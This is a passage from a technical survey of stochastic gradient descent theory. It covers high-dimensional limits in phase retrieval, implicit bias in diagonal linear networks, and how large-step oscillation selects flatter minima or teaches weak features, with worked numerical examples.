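*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) studies SGD that uses each example only once. It tracks a few summary quantities, such as the overlap with the signal, as the number of parameters grows. If the learning rate shrinks faster than a critical scale, these quantities follow gradient flow on the expected loss. At the critical scale, their dynamics include a correction that can change which states attract SGD and which repel it.

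For inputs whose coordinates have variance 1, the critical learning rate is c/d with c fixed, the same scale as in the linear regression example. A random step then adds order c²/d to the squared length of the parameters. There are d/c steps per unit of time, so the total added in that time is of order c and does not vanish as d grows.

Now apply this to phase retrieval with a teacher of length 1, labels y = (xᵀθ⋆)² + ε and the loss ((xᵀθ)² − y)². Let m = θᵀθ⋆, let q be the squared length of the student, and let v be the variance of the label noise ε. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d. As long as m is small, averaging the SGD step gives

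dm/dt = 12(1 − q)m,

dq/dt = 8q(1 − 3q) + 16cq(15q² − 6q + 3 + v).

The term with c is the correction. At m = 0 the student has learned nothing about the teacher, and q settles where its rate of change is zero. If q is below 1 there, a small overlap grows and SGD escapes towards the signal, but if q is above 1, the drift pulls the overlap back to zero.

| Label noise v | Step size c | q at the fixed point | Growth rate of m |
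|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.0465 | 1.07 | −0.8 |

Without label noise, the fixed point repels at every step size for which it exists. Above c ≈ 0.0901 it does not exist, and the student's length grows without limit. The fixed point attracts only if v exceeds 4, twice the variance of the noiseless labels, and c lies in a narrow window just below the largest value that keeps the length finite. For v = 10, the window runs from 0.0455 to 0.0475. So a step size that keeps the length finite can still prevent recovery, but only when the labels are very noisy.

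The diffusion approximation leads to the same equations as SGD in this limit, because the correction, which gradient flow lacks, depends only on the mean and covariance of the gradient. This agrees with Fan and Wang's finding that SGD and the diffusion approach the same equation when SGD rarely sees an example twice. In phase retrieval, a difference between SGD and the diffusion in high dimension would therefore have to come from repeated examples.

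Reusing data also helps without batch noise. An overlap that starts near 1/√d and grows exponentially takes time proportional to log d to become sizeable, so one-pass SGD needs about d log d examples. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues proved in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) that full-batch gradient descent can recover the signal exactly with a number of examples proportional to d, if the outputs of teacher and student are capped. Without the cap, and with a loss that rewards only the correlation between outputs and labels, full-batch training also fails when it has far fewer than d log d examples. Comparing one-pass SGD with gradient descent therefore mixes the effects of noise and data reuse. Mignacco and colleagues, and Kamali and Urbani, avoided this by reusing the data in every method.

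For some other teachers, reuse helps only if the step is large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, studied SGD that takes two consecutive steps on each fresh example. As with Fan and Wang's repeated examples, the second step contains powers of the label, and the contribution of yᵏ is proportional to (ηd)ᵏ⁻¹, where η is the learning rate of the first step. For the teacher y = w⋆³ − 3w⋆, where w⋆ is the teacher's projection, a suitable student needs roughly d examples if η is of order 1/d. If η is much smaller, the number of examples needed rises towards d², as in one-pass SGD. Phase retrieval does not benefit from this mechanism, because every power of its label is unchanged when w⋆ changes sign.

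## Diagonal linear networks: how step size and noise choose among solutions that fit the data

A diagonal linear network with more input features than training examples can fit the training labels exactly in infinitely many ways, unlike the student in phase retrieval. The learning rate and the noise affect which of these fits training reaches, and therefore how well the model predicts new data.

### Many exact fits, few useful inputs

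A diagonal linear network predicts xᵀβ, where each coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is the product of two trainable weights (β = u ⊙ v). The prediction is linear in the inputs but not in the weights, so the training loss is not convex. The loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)², whose minima differ in sharpness, is the single-input case.

A network trained on one example with inputs (1, 2) and label 2 fits it whenever β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, for example with β = (2, 0), (0.4, 0.8) or (0, 1). Of all solutions, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary length √(β₁² + β₂²). An ordinary linear model that starts from zero reaches this solution, with or without batch noise. The solution (0, 1) has the smallest ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + |β₂|, and is sparse, meaning that some of its coefficients are zero.

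A sparse solution is a good guess when only a few of the inputs affect the label. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) used 40 training examples with 100 independent Gaussian inputs, five of which affected the label. The smallest-ℓ2 solution is the projection of the true weights onto the 40 directions spanned by the examples. On average it misses 60% of the true weights' squared length, so its test error is 60% of the error from always predicting zero. The smallest-ℓ1 solution usually recovers the true weights exactly at these sizes.

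### The starting scale under gradient flow

Let gᵢ be the slope of the training loss with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow changes the two weights at the rates

duᵢ/dt = −gᵢvᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = −gᵢuᵢ.

The sum uᵢ + vᵢ therefore grows at the relative rate −gᵢ, and the difference uᵢ − vᵢ grows at the relative rate gᵢ. Their product, uᵢ² − vᵢ², stays constant. If training starts with uᵢ = √2 α and vᵢ = 0, so that β = 0, then

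βᵢ = α² sinh(2Gᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the integral of −gᵢ over time. In the example, the second input is twice as large as the first, so G₂ = 2G₁. Together with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, this determines the solution for every starting scale α:

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ | Test error if the teacher is (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.006 |
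| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 | 0.00006 |

When α is large, a small G is enough to fit the label. For small G, sinh is nearly linear, so the coefficients are nearly proportional to the inputs, as in linear regression. When α is small, G has to be large, and sinh grows exponentially, so the coefficient with the larger input fits the label almost alone.

For any dataset that the network can fit, the limit of gradient flow is the exact fit that minimises

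ψ(β) = ½ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) − √(βᵢ² + α⁴) + α²].

This function, the hyperbolic entropy, is roughly proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm when α is large and to the ℓ1 norm when α is very small. However, training takes longer with a smaller α because it starts closer to a saddle point of the loss, where all weights are zero.

### Noise as a smaller start

Pesme and his co-authors asked how batch noise changes this picture. Consider one step of SGD, and let zᵢ be the learning rate η times the batch's slope with respect to βᵢ. The step replaces uᵢ by uᵢ − zᵢvᵢ and vᵢ by vᵢ − zᵢuᵢ, which means that

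uᵢ + vᵢ is multiplied by 1 − zᵢ,

uᵢ − vᵢ is multiplied by 1 + zᵢ,

uᵢ² − vᵢ² is multiplied by 1 − zᵢ².

The last factor is below 1 for small steps of either sign. Steps of opposite sign cancel in their effect on β, but each one reduces uᵢ² − vᵢ², which gradient flow keeps constant. The network therefore ends up as if it had started from a smaller α.

Pesme and colleagues proved this for a diffusion in which noise causes the same loss. Like homogenised SGD in linear regression, their equation replaces the squared errors of individual examples with the average, m(t). With single-example batches, the limit minimises the same function ψ, but with a separate effective initialisation for each coefficient:

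α²_∞,i = α² exp(−ηhᵢ ∫₀^∞ m(t) dt),

where hᵢ is the mean square of input i over the training set. The effective initialisation is therefore smaller when the training error falls slowly. The structure of the noise matters here. SGD's noise is proportional to the weights and combines only the directions of the training inputs. Pesme and colleagues point out that the result would fail for noise of equal strength in all directions.

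The theorem holds with high probability if η is below an explicit but very strict bound. For the 40-example problem with five coefficients equal to 1, α = 0.1 and a success probability of 90%, the bound is about 0.000003. At that learning rate, the noise would reduce α by only about 0.001%. Pesme and colleagues consider part of the bound an artefact of the proof, and in their experiments they used the largest learning rate at which training converged.

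At that learning rate, SGD's solutions had lower test errors than those of full-batch gradient descent, and the sparsifying effects of the two methods differed by more than a factor of ten. Of two SGD runs on the same data, the one with the larger loss integral generalised better. Five SGD runs had training and test errors very similar to those of five runs of the diffusion.

Pesme and colleagues also tested the effective initialisation, α_∞, directly. Starting from α = 0.01, SGD found a better solution than gradient descent. They then calculated α_∞ from the SGD run and restarted gradient descent from α_∞. It converged to almost the same solution as SGD.

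### The theorem for discrete steps

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, removed the diffusion from the argument. Their theorem applies to SGD with any batch size and any sequence of learning rates, provided that training converges to an exact fit. The effective initialisation is now

α²_∞,i = α² exp(−Σₖ q(zₖ,ᵢ)), with q(z) = −ln|1 − z²|,

where the sum runs over all steps k. The limit is the exact fit that minimises the Bregman divergence

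D(β, β̃₀) = ψ_∞(β) − ψ_∞(β̃₀) − ∇ψ_∞(β̃₀)·(β − β̃₀).

Here ψ_∞ is the hyperbolic entropy with α_∞ in place of α. The divergence measures how far ψ_∞ at β lies above its tangent at the reference point β̃₀. For moderate learning rates, Even and colleagues show that β̃₀ is no larger than α² in any coordinate and treat it as zero, so that the limit minimises ψ_∞.

Both α_∞ and β̃₀ depend on the whole course of training, so we cannot use the theorem to predict the solution in advance, but it does show which features of a run affect the solution. Even and colleagues call the sum of the q terms the gain. For small z, q(z) is close to z², so the gain is roughly η² times the sum of the squared gradients.

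The formula also indicates when the diffusion should select the same solution as SGD. Suppose five coefficients equal 1 and the rest are near 0. A step with η = 0.1 on a typical example then removes roughly all of that example's prediction error. But if the error is 1, z is only about 0.1 for each coefficient, and q(z) = 0.01005 is almost equal to z² = 0.01. SGD can therefore overshoot the label of the example it has just drawn while the diffusion still gives nearly the right effective initialisation. With the full batch, the diffusion is gradient flow, which has no gain, whereas gradient descent still has one because its steps have finite length.

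Even and colleagues also proved convergence for learning rates up to a constant divided by LB, where L bounds the curvature of the batch losses with respect to β, and B is, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest possible size of the largest coefficient in an exact fit. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the expected total gain is of order

η (d/b) ln(1/α) ‖β‖₁,

where d is the number of inputs, b the batch size and ‖β‖₁ the smallest ℓ1 norm of an exact fit. A larger learning rate increases the gain even though it usually speeds up training. The learning rate and batch size enter only through η/b, as in the diffusion.

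Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the analysis to products of any number of weights. The limit again solves gradient flow's minimisation problem, but with a changed initialisation. For gradient descent, they show that the error term that changes the initialisation is at most a constant times the largest learning rate, under conditions that keep the rate fairly small.

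### Opposite effects on SGD and gradient descent

Even and colleagues found that large steps make full-batch gradient descent generalise worse, although the total gain alone would suggest that they help it too. They trained networks on 20 examples with 30 inputs each, three of which affected the label, starting from α = 0.1. At small learning rates, SGD with single-example batches and gradient descent both had about the same test error as gradient flow. As the learning rate rose, SGD's error fell and gradient descent's error increased.

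The reason is the distribution of the gain over the coefficients. For small α, the function that training minimises is approximately

Σᵢ [ln(1/α) + ½ gainᵢ] |βᵢ|.

This is a weighted ℓ1 norm that penalises coefficients with a larger gain more heavily. If the gain is uniform, the limit moves closer to the smallest-ℓ1 solution. If the gain is concentrated on the coefficients that the teacher uses, the penalty steers training away from those coefficients.

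In the example with inputs (1, 2), the slope for β₂ is always twice the slope for β₁, so the gain for β₂ is about four times as large. With α = 0.1, the penalties favour (0, 1) until the gains reach about 2.3 for β₁ and 9.2 for β₂. Beyond that, they favour (2, 0).

The slopes at the start of training explain why SGD avoids this problem. Suppose the teacher has four coefficients equal to 1 and the rest 0, and there are 50 examples with independent Gaussian inputs. The average squared slopes at β = 0 are then:

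| Batch | Coefficients the teacher uses | Other coefficients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| All 50 examples | 1.1 | 0.08 | 14 |

The loss on a single example has large slopes for nearly all coefficients, because one example is not enough to determine which inputs produced its label. Averaging over the dataset removes most of the slopes for irrelevant inputs. This helps gradient descent identify the right coefficients, but it also concentrates the gain on them.

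Even and colleagues observed this pattern in 100 runs of each method with 50 examples and 100 inputs, four of them relevant. SGD's gain was spread evenly across the coefficients, while gradient descent's was much larger on those of the four relevant inputs. They have not proved that the initial pattern persists throughout training, but in these runs the first few steps largely determined the pattern.

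Curvature also helps explain why gradient descent fails. In the two-input example, the sharpness at an exact fit with non-negative coefficients is at least 4 + 4β₂. At (0, 1) it is 8, so the curvature limit on the step size is 0.25. With η = 0.3, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η ≈ 6.67, so β₂ must be below 0.67. If the teacher is (0, 1), the test error is then at least 0.56, nearly three times that of the smallest-ℓ2 solution.

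In a run with 50 examples and 100 inputs, only two of which were relevant, gradient descent at first stayed close to gradient flow, which was heading for a sparse but sharp solution. Near that solution the learning rate exceeded the curvature limit, and the coefficients that the teacher used began to oscillate. Each oscillation added to their gain, and the coefficients gradually shrank towards zero. The run converged once the sharpness had fallen just below 2/η. SGD also fluctuated at learning rates close to the largest at which it converged, but the fluctuations affected all coefficients about equally.

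### When large steps do not hurt gradient descent

The reference point β̃₀ turns out to matter at large learning rates. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, rewrote Even and colleagues' result without it. The limit minimises

ψ_∞(β) + ½ Σᵢ Dᵢβᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the sum over all steps of ln|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z. They call D the Drift, although it has nothing to do with the drift of a diffusion. While a positive coefficient is growing, its slope is negative, so D is negative and makes that coefficient cheaper. The gain makes it more expensive.

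The Drift is negligible for small steps because it grows with the cube of z, while the gain grows with the square. At z = −0.1, a step adds 0.010 to the gain and −0.0007 to the Drift. At z = −0.8, it adds 1.02 to the gain and −0.60 to the Drift, and this Drift term cancels more than half of the extra penalty. During oscillation, the sign of z alternates, so successive contributions to the Drift nearly cancel while the gain keeps growing.

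Sanyal and colleagues demonstrate this with two training examples and three coefficients. The inputs are (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and both labels are 3.1. The sparse solution (0, 0, 3.1) has a sharpness of 6.2, and the denser solution (2.19, 2.19, 0) has one of 4.4. The sparse solution's sharpness limits the stable step size there to 0.32. With η = 0.3, just below that limit, the Drift largely offset the gain and gradient descent ended close to the sparse solution. With η = 0.4, gradient descent oscillated and put more weight on the other two coefficients.

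They also trained on 48 examples with 768 inputs each, four of which affected the label. The learning rate was 0.35 for the first 500 passes through the data and 0.05 afterwards. When they calculated gradient descent's solution from its gain alone, the result was much too dense. Adding the drift reproduced the solution that gradient descent actually reached, which was still denser than gradient flow's.

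SGD with batches of 12 also failed to recover the teacher in this test, so large steps do not guarantee a sparse solution for SGD either. The batch size may be part of the reason. By the estimate used in the table above, squared slopes are about four times as large for the relevant coefficients as for the others with a batch of 12, and 1.5 times as large with a single example. A modified update that shifts the gain towards coefficients with small slopes came much closer to the teacher than either method.

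### Two stochastic equations for fresh data

Pesme and colleagues derived their diffusion by matching the noise covariance, which the usual theory justifies only at small learning rates. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for a fixed learning rate as the number of inputs d grows. In this setting, SGD draws a new Gaussian example at every step, with uncorrelated inputs and a typical length of about 1.

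Write w for all the weights, G(w) for d times the gradient of the expected loss, and S(w) for a noise matrix that depends on the weights and the current error. One unit of time t corresponds to d SGD steps. The equation, a form of homogenised SGD, is

dw = −ηG(w) dt + ηS(w) dW.

The covariance-matched diffusion is

dw = −G(w) dt + √η S(w) dW.

In homogenised SGD, the drift and the noise are both proportional to η. In the covariance-matched equation, the drift does not depend on η and the noise is proportional to √η.

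García Malaxechebarría and colleagues proved that the expected loss, average curvature and similar summaries differ between SGD and homogenised SGD by at most a constant times d^(−ε), for any ε below ½. The bound holds with very high probability over any fixed time, as long as the weights stay bounded. The summaries also become deterministic, so different runs have almost the same loss curve. In simulations with d = 1,000, the loss of homogenised SGD followed that of SGD even at learning rates where training diverged.

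The theorem holds for the same reason as in linear regression. A single example typically gives a z of order η/√d, so individual jumps become negligible as d grows. But each step also reduces uᵢ² − vᵢ² by order η²/d, which adds up to order η² over d steps. The effective initialisation therefore still shrinks in the high-dimensional limit.

García Malaxechebarría and colleagues compared the two equations on a problem with 100 inputs, five of which affected the label. They ran SGD for 2,000 steps from α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, with 30 runs at each learning rate, and measured how far each equation's predicted loss was from SGD's. Homogenised SGD stayed close to SGD as the learning rate grew, while the covariance-matched diffusion became less accurate.

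This gap is hard to attribute to the noise model. At a constant learning rate, homogenised SGD becomes exactly the covariance-matched equation if time is measured as ηt instead of t. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues note this change of time scale but stress that the two equations have different justifications, one for many inputs and the other for small steps. Equations that differ only in time scale must still predict the same distribution of losses after the same number of SGD steps, so the gap in the simulations must come from how they matched the time scales, from the numerical solution or from chance variation between runs. With the correct time scale, their theorem also supports the covariance-matched equation at a learning rate that does not vanish.

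García Malaxechebarría and colleagues analyse how the loss and curvature change during training, and leave to future work the question of which exact fit SGD selects on a fixed dataset. In some of their simulations, a larger learning rate made the loss rise temporarily while the average curvature fell sharply. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples whose inputs all vary, only the teacher's coefficients give zero expected loss. Different weights u and v can produce those coefficients, but they make the same predictions. A high-dimensional theory of how SGD chooses among solutions would have to include repeated examples, which caused the difference between SGD and the diffusion for the sine student.

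## Two-layer networks: what sustained oscillation changes

In diagonal linear networks, large steps changed the solution that full-batch gradient descent reached. Simpler two-layer networks show how this happens. If the learning rate is too large for the local curvature, the predictions swing above and below the labels, and these swings change the weights in a way that gradient flow does not. Without batch noise, the diffusion approximation is the same as gradient flow, so it misses these effects.

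### How oscillation balances two weights

In the single-input case, now with weights u and v, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The minima lie on the curve uv = 1 and all make the same predictions, but their sharpness, u² + v², is lowest at the balanced minimum (1, 1), where it equals 2.

Let r = uv − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent gives

u′ = u − ηrv, v′ = v − ηru,

so, as in the diagonal network, it multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²r². A smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum, because the sharpness at a minimum is √((u² − v²)² + 4).

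Now start at (2, 0.6), where the error is 0.2 and the imbalance is 3.64. Gradient flow preserves the imbalance and ends at (1.97, 0.51), with a sharpness of 4.15. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends at the same point to two decimals. The curvature limit there is 0.48, so a run with η = 0.6 cannot settle at that point:

| Step (η = 0.6) | u | v | uv | u² − v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.64 |
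| 1 | 1.93 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 1.59 | 0.87 | 1.38 | 1.77 |
| Limit | 1.45 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

At first the error changes sign and grows by up to half at each step. Larger swings reduce the imbalance faster, until the surrounding minima are flat enough for the swings to die out. The final sharpness is 2.57, well below the stability limit of 3.33 for η = 0.6. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses bursts of oscillation that start close to the stability limit and finds the same overshoot into the stable part of the curve.

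The corrected drift from the small-rate theory, which replaces L with L + (η/4)|∇L|², does not reproduce this. It reduces the imbalance at the relative rate ηr², but its error shrinks smoothly instead of oscillating. From the same start with η = 0.6, the corrected flow lowers the imbalance by about 0.1%, while gradient descent lowers it by 56%.

### Flatter minima than gradient flow

Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, proved a general version for networks with one input and any number of hidden units. The weights are two vectors a and b, and the loss is ½(a·b − Φ)² with a positive target Φ. Let r₀ be the initial error and S₀ the initial value of |a|² + |b|². The theorem requires

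η < min{ 1/(2|r₀|), 2/√(S₀² + 4Φ²) }.

Every nonzero initial imbalance aᵢ² − bᵢ² then ends closer to zero but never reaches it. Gradient flow, by contrast, keeps each imbalance constant. The second bound on η keeps the learning rate below the curvature limit, because |a|² + |b|² cannot exceed √(S₀² + 4Φ²) during training.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies a + b by 1 − ηr and a − b by 1 + ηr, so the product |a + b||a − b| shrinks by a factor of 1 − η²r². Gradient flow preserves this product. The sharpness at a minimum is √(|a + b|²|a − b|² + 4Φ²), so gradient descent ends at a flatter minimum than gradient flow unless the product is zero from the start.

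Within the theorem's range, the effect can be small. For the starting point (2, 0.6), the theorem covers learning rates up to 0.42. At η = 0.4, the final sharpness is 4.12, compared with 4.15 for gradient flow. The much larger drop at η = 0.6 comes from the growing oscillation, which the theorem's conditions exclude. Beneventano and Woodworth also have results for larger learning rates, where training still converges but possibly very slowly.

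Beneventano and Woodworth describe a trade-off between speed and flatness. The total reduction in imbalance depends on η² times the sum of the squared errors over training, so a run whose error falls slowly ends at a flatter minimum. In diagonal networks trained with SGD, a slower fall in the loss likewise produced a smaller effective initialisation, which affected the predictions. The reduced imbalance in Beneventano and Woodworth's model does not change the predictions, and they acknowledge that any benefit for generalisation would have to come from more complex models.

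### Orbits of period two

If the learning rate η is above 1, every minimum of ½(uv − 1)² is too sharp for gradient descent to settle there. For η between 1 and 1.5, Chen and Bruna (2023) proved in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* that the difference u − v shrinks to zero, provided that both weights stay positive.

Once the weights are equal, each follows gradient descent on the loss ¼(x² − 1)². With η = 1.1, each weight alternates between about 1.12 and 0.81, as in the earlier example. This alternation is called an orbit of period two. Near this orbit, a step from the higher point multiplies u − v by 1.27, and a step from the lower point multiplies it by 0.63. The two steps together shrink the difference by about 20%, so the oscillation keeps balancing the weights even though the error never disappears.

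Chen and Bruna proved convergence to the orbit for learning rates between 1 and about 1.12, apart from exceptional starting points. At η = 1.25 their simulation settled into a cycle of four points, again with equal weights.

They also give a condition for a one-dimensional loss f to have such orbits at learning rates just above the curvature limit. At the minimum, the third derivative must be non-zero and the derivatives must satisfy

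3(f‴)² > f″f⁗.

A parabola fails the condition because its third derivative is zero, so gradient descent on it diverges. In a loss that meets the condition, the average pull towards the minimum weakens as the swings widen, which stops them from growing. A related condition covers some losses with a zero third derivative, and squared errors of functions such as sine and tanh satisfy one of the two conditions. When Chen and Bruna trained small ReLU networks on images of the digits 0 and 1 at large learning rates, the gradient during oscillation pointed almost exactly along the sharpest direction. The loss along that direction met the condition at nearly all the points they checked. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (2026) proves convergence to orbits of period two near whole families of flat minima.

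A network can learn while its weights oscillate. For a student with a single ReLU neuron, v·max(0, w·x), and a teacher of the same form, Chen and Bruna proved that w aligns with the teacher's direction while the magnitudes of v and w keep oscillating. The proof assumes training on the expected loss over inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, a small balanced initialisation, and a learning rate up to 10% above the stability limit for the flattest minimum.

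They then tested a student with 16 ReLU neurons and trainable weights in both layers. The teacher summed the positive parts of its 16 inputs. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by k and dividing its output weight by k leaves its function unchanged, so the exact fits form a family that varies in sharpness. The student started close to a sharp member of this family, with k ranging from 1 to 1.94 across the neurons, and trained by full-batch gradient descent on 10,000 points.

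With a learning rate of 0.5, below the stability limit of about 2.5, every neuron kept its initial ratio of input to output weights for all 100 epochs. With a learning rate of 2.6, all the ratios moved to about 1.21, the value at which the minimum is flattest, and the network kept oscillating around that minimum. Chen and Bruna then lowered the rate from 2.6 to 0.5 for another 20 epochs, and the network converged to a nearby minimum that was much flatter than the one reached with 0.5 throughout. Both runs ended with the same learning rate, so the earlier oscillation caused the difference in flatness. But all the exact fits in this family compute the same function, so the oscillation selected a flatter minimum without improving accuracy.

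Something similar happens in deep linear networks with several parallel pathways that can share a task. According to *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), gradient flow and gradient descent at small learning rates both concentrate the task in one pathway. Once the learning rate exceeds that solution's stability limit, oscillation spreads the task across the pathways. With three layers and two pathways, the evenly shared solution is about 21% flatter than the concentrated one.

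### Chaos near the critical learning rate

Larger learning rates do not always lead to flatter minima. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, calculated the exact learning rate up to which gradient descent converges from a given start. For the loss ½(uv − 1)² it is

η_crit = min{ 1, 8 / (S + √(S² − 16r)) },

where S = u² + v² and r is the error at the start. For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a minimum below this rate and fails to converge to one above it. Close to an exact fit, the second term is about 4/S, twice the curvature limit there. From (2, 0.6) the critical rate is 0.96, so the run with η = 0.6 was well inside the convergent range.

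At η = 0.9 the path becomes erratic. Gradient descent from (2, 0.6) ends near (−1.1, −0.9), with both signs reversed, while gradient descent from (2.05, 0.6) ends near (1.2, 0.9). Both runs include a step with η|r| above √2. On such a step, the factor 1 − η²r² is below −1, so the imbalance grows in magnitude.

Liang and Montúfar proved that this sensitivity persists at arbitrarily small scales. When the learning rate η is below 1, any region around a point on the boundary between starts that converge and starts that do not, however small, contains starts that lead to minima with every sharpness from 2 to 2/η. This range is 2 to 2.2 at η = 0.9 and 2 to 20 at η = 0.1. Near the boundary, the curvature limit therefore caps the final sharpness but does not determine where below the cap a run will end. This happens because a gradient step folds the parameter space, mapping several separate regions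 onto the same one, and repeated folding pulls neighbouring starts apart.

Without a penalty on the weights, the boundary is smooth, apart from a set of starts with zero volume. Adding a small penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) turns it into a fractal, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself at every scale. Liang and Montúfar estimated its dimension as 1.249 for a network with two weights, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. It is then almost impossible to tell whether a start near the boundary will converge. The penalty leaves only two best solutions, (√(1 − λ), √(1 − λ)) and its mirror image. At small learning rates gradient descent goes to the nearer one, but from a start close to the boundary it may go to either.

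They observed a similar change in a three-layer ReLU network trained by full-batch gradient descent on two classes of CIFAR-10. At moderately large learning rates, the final sharpness was close to 2/η, as in earlier work on the edge of stability. At still larger rates, small changes in η made the final sharpness vary over almost the whole range below 2/η. At such rates, even weak batch noise could change which minimum a run reaches, so comparing SGD with the diffusion would require the distribution of final minima over many runs.

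### How oscillation can teach a weak feature

In the two-weight and teacher-student networks above, oscillation could not affect the test error, because all the minima it could lead to make the same predictions. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a classification problem in which oscillation does affect the test error.

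Each example has a label y of 1 or −1 and an input made of three patches. One patch always contains a weak feature, yw, where w is a fixed vector. In most examples another patch contains a strong feature, ys, where s is much longer than w and perpendicular to it. The remaining patches contain noise. The weak feature could be the shape of an object in a photograph, and the strong one a background that usually accompanies it. A network that has learned only the strong feature does no better than chance on examples that lack it.

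The network has two layers, with m filters for each class and a fixed second layer. A filter's output on a patch is the square of their inner product, or zero if the inner product is negative. Training uses one example per step, in the same order in every pass. Lu and colleagues call this SGD, but only the initialization is random, so any oscillation comes from the step size.

The mechanism already appears with a single example that has both features and no noise. Let F be the network's output times the label, so that a perfect fit means F = 1. Let A be a filter's inner product with the strong feature and B its inner product with the weak one. If both are positive, one step gives

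A′ = A[1 + (2η|s|²/m)(1 − F)],

B′ = B[1 + (2η|w|²/m)(1 − F)].

The same error, 1 − F, drives both, but A changes faster because s is longer. Until the weak feature is learned, F is roughly the average of A² over the filters.

At a small learning rate, the error stays positive until A has grown enough to fit the label, and then it vanishes. If s is five times as long as w, the logarithm of A grows 25 times as fast as that of B. If A must grow a hundredfold to fit the label, B grows by only about 20% before the error vanishes and growth stops. Lu and colleagues proved that for learning rates up to m/(6|s|²), the response to the weak feature stays close to its initial size, both for one example and for a full training set.

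With sustained oscillation, F keeps crossing 1 while A stays bounded. If one step multiplies A by 1.5, the next has to multiply it by 2/3 to bring it back. These factors require errors proportional to 0.5 and −0.33 respectively, which do not cancel. The sum of the errors therefore keeps growing, and B grows with it.

For example, with 2η|s|²/m = 1.2, F alternates between about 0.53 and 1.30. The errors are 0.47 and −0.30, which sum to 0.17. If s is again five times as long as w, B grows by about 0.8% every two steps, or tenfold in roughly 600 steps. With a single example there is no batch noise, so the diffusion approximation would follow gradient flow and leave the weak feature unlearned.

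For a full training set, the theorem of Lu and colleagues requires s to be at least 100 times as long as w and the learning rate to satisfy

m/(4|s|²) ≤ η ≤ 2m/(5|s|²).

It also assumes that training oscillates, meaning that, for some constant δ between 0.2 and 0.8, F differs from 1 by at least δ whenever SGD draws an example with the strong feature. Then, with high probability, the weak feature at some point contributes at least δ/4 to the output for at least one of the two classes. This exceeds the contribution of the noise, so the network correctly classifies new examples of that class even if they lack the strong feature. Lu and colleagues say that a longer analysis would extend the result to both classes and to all later times.

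They assume the oscillation instead of deriving it from the learning rate, and *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) also states that the result is conditional on errors staying away from zero. With a single noiseless example, this assumption conflicts with the permitted learning rates. While B is negligible, A follows the same recursion as gradient descent on ¼(x² − 1)² with learning rate 2η|s|²/m. The oscillation lasts only if this rate exceeds 1, but the permitted range corresponds to values from 0.5 to 0.8. At those values, F never exceeds 1.08 from a small start, and it soon comes within 0.2 of the label. The argument about errors that do not cancel is still sound, but in this simple case it needs a larger learning rate than the theorem allows.

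Lu and colleagues trained a network with eight filters per class on 16 examples, two of which lacked the strong feature. The strong feature had length 2, the weak feature 0.4 and the noise about 0.8. With these values, the theorem covers learning rates from 0.5 to 0.8, and sustained oscillation in the single-example model requires a rate above 1. They compared a rate of 1.2, which is above both limits, with 0.1. At 1.2, the outputs on examples with the strong feature kept oscillating while the response to the weak feature grew. At 0.1, the outputs converged and the response to the weak feature stayed near its initial size.

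The test set had 32 examples, four of which lacked the strong feature. Average accuracy over five random seeds was 99.38% at the large learning rate and 93.75% at the small one. An accuracy of 93.75% means two errors per test set, as expected from guessing on those four examples. The gain therefore depends on how often the strong feature is missing, and it would disappear if every test example contained it.

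Oscillation in a strong feature is not always what makes a network learn a weak one. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer linear network that receives a large input irrelevant to the label and a small input that determines it. The weight on the irrelevant input oscillates and causes spikes in the loss, while the first-layer weight on the relevant input grows at every step. The oscillation limits the final sharpness to about 2/η, but every minimum of this loss ignores the irrelevant input and predicts the label exactly. In Lu and colleagues' problem, the strong feature does predict the label, so a network can fit most of the training examples without the weak one, and only continued errors make it learn both.

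## Deep networks: testing whether a diffusion reproduces SGD

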